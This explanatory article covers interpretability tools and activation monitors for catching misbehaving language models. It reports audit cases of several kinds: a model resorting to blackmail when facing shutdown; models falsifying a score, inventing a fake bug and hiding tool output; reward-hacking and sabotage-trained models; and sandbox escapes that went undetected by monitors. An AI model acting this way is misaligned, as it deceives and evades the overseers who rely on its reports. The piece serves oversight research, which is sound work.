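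Planning even one word ahead can be difficult for small models. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" requires knowing that "accountant" comes next. Qwen3 14B chose "an" correctly more than 80 percent of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In a related task with numbers, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained but did not use that answer to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

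Deleting the "accountant" features lowered the probability of "an", and strengthening them raised it, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often failed the task. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the default. Most of the effect on "an" must pass through later features that choose the article, because it became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features while holding all other features fixed. If the effect arose only because the vector for "accountant" resembles the one for "an", holding the other features fixed would not have weakened it.

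Maar and colleagues found that steering at the question mark changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models. Small models can therefore respond to a planned noun when steering strengthens it, even if they seldom do so unaided. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on ordinary text puts little pressure on models to learn more planning than this. During training, the model always predicts the next word from the correct preceding text, so it never has to continue from a badly chosen "a". Training in which a model continues from its own output may create more pressure to plan.

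### Words in the J-lens during safety audits

An overseer is more interested in plans that a model has reason to conceal than in rhymes, which are harmless and for which a researcher knows the word to look for in advance. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut the assistant down that day. At the emails about the affair, the J-lens gave "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, it gave "threat" and "survival". At the last position before the model's reply, it gave words including "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

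Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs on six versions of the scenario, even though the sequence looks like a plan taking shape. The emails describe a secret that gives whoever knows it power over the executive, so a model that only understood the plot would probably produce "leverage" and "blackmail" as well. The reading cannot distinguish this from a model that was planning blackmail, or from one that considered it and rejected it, as Sonnet 4.5 may have done.

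In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-lens while the model typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence in which it decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an aim to make the numbers look plausible. The falsification was already visible in what the model wrote, so the lens added only a possible interpretation of it.

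Two other Opus 4.6 transcripts show why the timing of a word matters. In one, the model failed to find a bug and decided to insert a fake one. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception, which makes it better evidence of a plan than a word that appears during the act. In the other, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, so there was nothing yet to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. It reflected the situation rather than a plan, even though the model later concealed something.

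These are also selected examples. The J-lens produces a list of words for every token at every layer. For a 5,000-token transcript, the 14 depths that Gurnee and colleagues sampled in the workspace band would yield 70,000 lists, and a few could contain a sinister word by chance. Using a fixed list of words and a comparison model reduces this problem, and the study used both in a more systematic test.

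That test used a model that researchers had trained on documents about cheating in programming tasks and then on tasks where it could cheat. The cheating spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model and an unaltered one 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens output. On a request for a function to check credit card numbers, the misaligned model's J-lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the first word of the reply, while the unaltered model's showed words such as "code" and "request". The same contrast appeared across the 40 requests, most strongly when the researchers made the reply begin with "I". It was weaker on average over the first 20 tokens of the model's own replies.

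The lens therefore detected a difference between the two models on requests that gave no hint of one. But the words were already common after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised any cheating. They may reflect a learned association between coding and deception rather than a plan to sabotage this particular function. A second model, which researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that grade its answers, had "reward" and "bias" in its J-lens even when asked to multiply 17 by 23. This constant signal could help identify a badly trained model, but it cannot show which of the model's answers are dishonest.

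### Removing the awareness of a test

Anthropic's summary of the research compares an untested readout to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, as if the model had recognised that the situation was staged. To test these readouts, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens of this kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", and removed their directions from the workspace layers at every token position.

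| | Unaltered model | Test-awareness directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model stated that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

With the directions, the model's written reasoning often began by describing the situation as a test of its ethics. Without them, it treated the shutdown as real and decided on blackmail in 7 percent of runs. In most of the other runs it still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. Awareness of the test was therefore only one of the reasons for its good behaviour.

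If all the runs were independent, a difference of thirteen attempts to none would be very unlikely by chance, but the runs came from only six prompts. A more serious worry is that removing 28 directions at every token could impair the model's judgement in general. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength and comparing the results would test this. The edit also covered the whole workspace band, so the result does not show at which layer the awareness affects the decision.

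The experiment shows that a belief about the situation influenced the model's choice. "Fictional" describes the scenario, not an action, so it is not an intention under the definition used here. The researchers did not remove "leverage" or "blackmail", so the experiment does not show whether those words represented a plan.

### Edits that identify an intention

A much simpler experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to isolating an intention. They showed a model a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told it that the last result had made it either happy or sad. They then asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and answer with one letter. The prompt mentioned both options, but at its final full stop the J-lens mainly showed words for the appropriate one, such as "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. These words appeared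 in layers 38 to 79 on the percentage scale. When the researchers swapped the two sets of words, the model's choice flipped in both directions.

Topic alone would not explain this, since both prompts covered both strategies. Nanda considers the case particularly compelling because there is no obvious reason for a full stop in the user's message to encode the model's next choice. However, the decision was explicit, and the instructions had named the options. A model might represent a decision differently if it were hiding it.

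Training can also put words into the workspace that then affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect in writing on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 (1 is fully dishonest), and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-lens before the model replied. Removing 176 such words from the trained model raised its score to 0.22. Removing them from the original model left its score at 0.25, so the removal does not make every model less honest. In a second test, which involved deceptive role-play, removing the words reversed only part of the improvement.

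A similar edit could settle whether "leverage" in the blackmail scenario reflected an intention or only the topic of the emails. The altered model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, which an intention would explain. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the directions for "leverage" and "blackmail" also removed, then ask the model to summarise the emails. If it no longer made threats but could still explain the affair and why it mattered, the edit would have removed an intention and left the topic intact.

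## Choosing layers for a monitor and what it would miss

Researchers can test whether a word in the workspace reflects an intention by removing it and running the scenario again. A company whose model writes millions of responses a day cannot do that for each one. It needs an activation monitor, a detector that processes the activations once, as the model produces them, and determines whether to raise an alarm. A reliable map of the stages should help its builders choose which layer to monitor, though how much it helps depends on the other parts of the monitor.

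### From activations to an alarm

The builder first decides which text the monitor will read. To catch a user who asks for help with a cyberattack, the monitor can read the prompt, but to catch a model that lies, it has to read the response. The builder then trains a probe on labelled examples, as in the probing studies, to give high scores to tokens from bad examples and low scores to tokens from harmless ones.

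A monitor that scores each token must combine the scores into one verdict for the whole text. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which ten in a row ask for something harmful and score 5, while the rest score −1. The mean is $(10 \times 5 - 90)/100 = -0.4$, so a monitor that flags positive means would miss the prompt. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but one noisy token would be enough for a false alarm, and a longer text is more likely to contain such a token. A compromise is to average over a sliding window of ten tokens and take the highest average. The ten harmful tokens still give 5, while a single stray 5 among harmless tokens gives $(5 - 9)/10 = -0.4$.

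Finally, the builder sets a threshold using examples that were not used in training. A lower threshold catches more bad texts but also raises more false alarms. When a score exceeds the threshold, the system can block the response or send it to a slower, more accurate check, such as a second language model and then a person.

### Probes for deception and for misuse

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on simple contrasts between honest and deceptive instructions, then tested it in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the test. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses,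 it caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

Their main probe read layer 22 of 80, at 28 percent depth. If Llama's workspace began at the same relative depth as Claude's, this layer would lie below it. The boundaries measured in Claude may not apply to Llama, but the result is a reason not to look for deception only in a workspace band.

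Google DeepMind has taken probes into a commercial product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Every probe read a single layer from the middle of the model, and most of the work went into pooling. An attention probe learns how much each token should count. The version they selected for further tests applies these learned weights $\alpha_j$ to the token scores $v_j$ within a window of ten tokens, and takes the highest result:

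$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}.$$

The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same prompts. The long prompts contain large amounts of code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
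|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The share of long attacks missed ranged from 1.3 to 99.1 percent with the layer unchanged. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

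For the weighted error in the last column, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because almost every prompt is harmless. They gave the lowest weight to false alarms on legitimate security questions.

The published results show that the best probes have an error close to a language model's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. One passage of the paper states that a version of the probe outperforms all the language models, but the results give that version an error of 2.50 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04 percent. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain ones, about 8 percent of the total, gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

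The legitimate security questions test whether a probe has learned to detect more than a topic. One is a request to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, which uses much the same vocabulary as a request for help with an attack. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of short questions of this kind and 11.5 percent of longer conversations. A monitor for a model's own intentions would have the same problem, and it would be harder to solve, because researchers can write thousands of harmful requests but have few real examples of a model scheming.

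### One layer or several

Builders usually choose a layer without any theory of stages, by training a probe at each of several depths and keeping the one that scores best on held-out examples. Armstrong and colleagues held out a fifth of their data for this and selected layers at 56 to 70 percent depth for answer correctness. Where accuracy plateaus across layers, as it did for several properties in the probing studies, any layer on the plateau will do.

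A monitor can also read many layers at once. It could join their activations into one long vector, but for a model with 80 layers of 8,192 numbers each, the probe would have 655,360 weights to fit, often from a few hundred examples. It could instead run a separate probe at each layer and raise an alarm if any probe fires. If each probe had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be $1 - 0.99^{80}$, or about 55 percent. Probes at neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the actual combined rate would be lower. The builder would still have to raise the thresholds, which would lose some of the benefit of reading many layers.

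Belrose and colleagues used two detectors for prompt injections, one based on all layers and one on a single middle layer. Comparing them gives no reason to expect a large gain from reading more layers, although the detectors also differed in other ways.

Reading several layers should help most when the information moves between tokens. In Gemma-3 27B, the choice of rhyme moves from the last word of a line to the newline about halfway through the layers. A monitor that read one layer before this transition and one after it would have two chances to find the plan, at different tokens. A map of the stages would help the builder choose two layers that differ enough to be worth combining.

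### What probing every layer costs

Knowing which layer to probe saves almost no computation once the monitor is running, because even probing every layer adds very little. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, to process one token. To score that token, a linear probe multiplies each of a layer's 8,192 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations, or one part in 8.5 million of the model's total. Linear probes on all 80 layers would add 0.001 percent, and small neural networks with 100 hidden units at every layer would add about 0.1 percent.

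Using one layer instead of all 80 saves more space during training. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations take up 16 kilobytes per token, so a single prompt of a million tokens fills 16 gigabytes. Storing all 80 layers would take 1.3 terabytes for the same prompt. Even with only one layer, Kramár and colleagues could not fit their long-prompt activations into their processors' memory.

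A stage map could also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. Suppose a builder has only 20 recordings of real scheming and wants to pick the best of 80 layers. If a probe's true recall is 80 percent, its measured recall on 20 cases has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so a layer may score highest by luck. Searching only ten plausible layers reduces that risk. This matters less for common properties, since Armstrong and colleagues found that 50 examples were enough and doubling the number brought no improvement.

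A stage map is most useful when the decoder needs a lot of compute. A full J-lens reading multiplies the activation by a square matrix and then by the unembedding. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes about 2.2 billion operations, or 1.6 percent of the compute needed to run the model. Reading all 80 layers would more than double the total compute, while reading 14 layers in the workspace band would add 22 percent. An overseer who only wants to track a fixed list of 100 words can calculate their directions in advance, which reduces the compute to that of a small probe.

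### Rare events and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 95 percent of bad responses and flags 1 percent of good ones. Out of a million responses, 100 are bad and it catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good responses. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

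$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} = 0.94\ \text{percent}.$$

A better layer would do little to change this. If it halved the false-alarm rate without lowering recall, reviewers would have 5,000 fewer cases to read, but precision would still be below 2 percent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Such a rate is also hard to test, because zero false alarms on 30,000 harmless texts would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000.

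Escalation helps more. Suppose a second monitor reviews the 10,094 flagged responses and confirms 90 percent of the bad ones and 1 percent of the good ones. About 86 bad and 100 good responses remain, so precision rises to 46 percent while recall falls only to 86 percent. If the second monitor is a language model that uses as much compute as the first, it adds about 1 percent to the total compute. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Both could easily flag a legitimate question about a famous break-in, which would lower precision. OpenAI has chosen wider coverage for GPT-6 Astra. According to the model's system card, OpenAI monitors all tool-using activity in the public deployment for misalignment, which takes significant compute.

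A better layer could help in the second step if it made different mistakes from the first step. For example, a deception probe at 28 percent depth and another near the output would be useful together if they wrongly flagged different harmless texts. Measuring how much their errors overlap would be a better way to judge the value of a second layer than comparing the two layers' accuracy.

### Natural language autoencoders

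A probe gives an overseer a number without explaining what triggered it, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The "verbaliser" receives an activation $h_\ell$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The "reconstructor" (AR), a copy cut off after layer $\ell$, estimates the activation from $z$ alone. Training rewards the pair for making the error $\|h_\ell - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$ small. The trained NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

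Each NLA reads one layer, usually in the middle or later part of the stack. Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, reads layer 20. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the independent developer ceselder, reads layer 42, about two-thirds of the way up the 64-layer model. A reading can therefore miss a plan because the builder trained the NLA for the wrong layer.

An experiment with the rabbit couplet shows the problem. At the newline after "grab it", the NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the residual stream at that token and layer. When they scaled the difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about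 half the time. They suggest that the plan may have more effect at another layer, may extend over several tokens, or may be partly lost in the reconstruction. Ma and Rui found that the token that controls the rhyme in Gemma depends on the layer, which makes the first two explanations plausible.

The descriptions are also unreliable about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a text's theme are plausible, but only 24 percent of claims about details are. The post also shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee true descriptions. It compares two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the normal way, starting from Claude's summaries of texts, and another trained starting from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The second explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for the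 first, even though 99.3 percent of the second's claims were implausible.

One likely reason is that both kinds of description quote the latest token correctly, and this token accounts for much of the reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and only 7.6 percent of the normally trained version's claims were correct, a far lower rate than for Anthropic's. The experiment still shows that a high reconstruction score is no evidence that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be correct, and checking them with another method.

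NLAs take too much compute for routine use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every position of a 5,000-token transcript at one layer would take 1.5 million tokens. Covering 80 layers would take 80 times as many and require 80 separately trained NLAs. If a probe that needs little compute first picks out ten suspicious tokens, the NLA has to generate only 3,000 tokens. An NLA is therefore better suited to the last step of a monitor, or to audits, where it raised the rate at which an auditor found a model's hidden motive from under 3 percent to between 12 and 15 percent. Knowing the right layer also matters most for NLAs, because choosing the wrong one wastes the training of a whole NLA.

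### Habits outside the workspace

A monitor that reads the workspace can detect only what enters it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* showed that Claude can write fluently and break lines at the right length without relying on the J-space. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough in training, such as leaving a certain flaw in its code, might carry it out just as automatically.

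We don't yet know whether this happens. The misaligned coding model with "fake" and "secretly" in its J-space does not settle the question, because those words may have come from the documents it was trained on. A fairer test would train a model on the behaviour without any description of it, and check whether the J-lens readings fade as training continues.

A linear probe at the same layer is less likely to fail this way, because it can use any direction in the residual stream, and most of what the stream contains lies outside the J-space. But the probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, while the J-lens can reveal something nobody thought to look for. The lens can also miss a plan that no single token expresses.

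### Plans spread over many steps

Suppose an agent copies a file in its third action, changes a permission in its fortieth and sends the file out in its ninetieth. Each action may look harmless at the token where it happens, and a ten-token window cannot combine evidence from all three. The Gemini probes have this weakness on a smaller scale. The selected probe missed 8.6 percent of short attacks but 26 percent of attacks that developed over several conversation turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can relate one turn to another, missed 8.6 percent of the short attacks and 13.5 percent of the multi-turn ones. A middle layer can help only if the model has gathered the relevant parts of the plan at the token the monitor reads.

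Models often keep long plans in their written reasoning (chain of thought), where they can look up a step when they need it instead of holding the whole plan in their activations. Reading such a plan in the text is simpler than decoding it from a layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that reading the chain of thought gives overseers a chance to catch an intention to misbehave, but that this chance may not last.

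According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), monitoring typically involves one advanced model reviewing another's actions and reasoning text. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

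According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside estimate on a wider range of tasks, puts Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

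In another test, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

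OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes two obstacles to monitoring models through their reasoning text that will probably persist. Models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls measures of these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

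These results strengthen the case for activation monitors, because a calculation the model doesn't write out must take place in its layers. But the monitors tested read actions and text, so the results don't show that a probe would have caught what those monitors missed. Running a probe on the undetected sandbox escapes would test this. Any monitor may also lose accuracy as users or models adapt to it.

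### Boundaries that move between models

A layer that works for monitoring one model may not work for another. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B gather context at different relative depths, and the workspace blocks are less distinct in Qwen 3.6 than in Claude. Even within one model, a probe at a low layer could work in English but fail in Odia, because the model may need more layers to assemble Odia words.

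A builder can deal with most of this by repeating the layer search for every new model, which takes little work if labelled examples are available. The problem is harder when the data change and the model stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for correct answers on science questions and on common misconceptions were close to perpendicular in two of the models they examined, with a cosine similarity below 0.15. A direction fitted to one kind of question therefore failed on the other, even at a layer that suited both. If deception about a file and deception about a motive differ in the same way, a monitor will need training examples of both as well as the right layer.

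### Models that reason without words

Some newer designs can pass a result from a high layer back to a lower one without first turning it into a token. A latent-reasoning model feeds an activation back in as its next input, so it can run through all its layers many times without producing text. A looped transformer repeats a block of layers before it produces each token, which adds steps within a single forward pass.

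The looped design became controversial in September 2026. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) describes concerns that OpenAI had used it in part of Astra and that other companies would use it more heavily, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the written reasoning legible.

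According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation, with an introduction, of an article by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the computation in current leading models is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. Raschka accepts that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, as OpenAI reports in its system card, but sees no evidence that looping is the cause. He thinks a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less of its reasoning.

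A probe can still read a looped model's activations, but if the block containing layer 20 runs four times, "layer 20" refers to four different states for each token. Blayney and colleagues found that each pass through such a block often repeats a sequence of stages, so a probe trained on the first pass may or may not work on the third. The monitor's builder has to choose a pass as well as a layer, or train on all the passes.

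Latent reasoning raises the further question of whether the hidden steps have readable contents at all. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied this in a three-layer model that passes through six hidden "thoughts" before it answers. Its task is a chain of sums in which each result depends on the one before:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

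For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is $3 \times 4 + 1 = 13$. The next step gives $13 \times 5 + 1 = 66$, and the answer is the remainder after dividing by 50, which is 16. On problems of this length, both the logit lens and linear probes found the intermediate result in all six thoughts. To see where the model used this result, Liang and Pan changed the second input and then patched in activations from a correct run. Patching the start of the hidden sequence or its first two thoughts restored many or all of the correct answers, but patching a late thought restored none. A monitor reading the last thought would have found the right number where changing it no longer affected the answer.

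With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic, which can merge different values. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 50 turns both 1 and 6 into 10, so the model can sometimes discard earlier results without harming the answer. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, values no longer merged except when an input was zero, and the model had to keep track of everything. The readable steps then largely disappeared, and accuracy dropped too. The missing readings therefore look more like a sign of failed reasoning than of successful reasoning in a hidden form.

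This was a tiny model trained on one artificial task, so it provides little evidence about how a large latent-reasoning model would store a plan. It does suggest how to test a monitor for such a model. The builder would need tasks with known intermediate steps, and would have to measure, at every layer and every hidden thought, whether each step is readable and whether changing it alters the answer.
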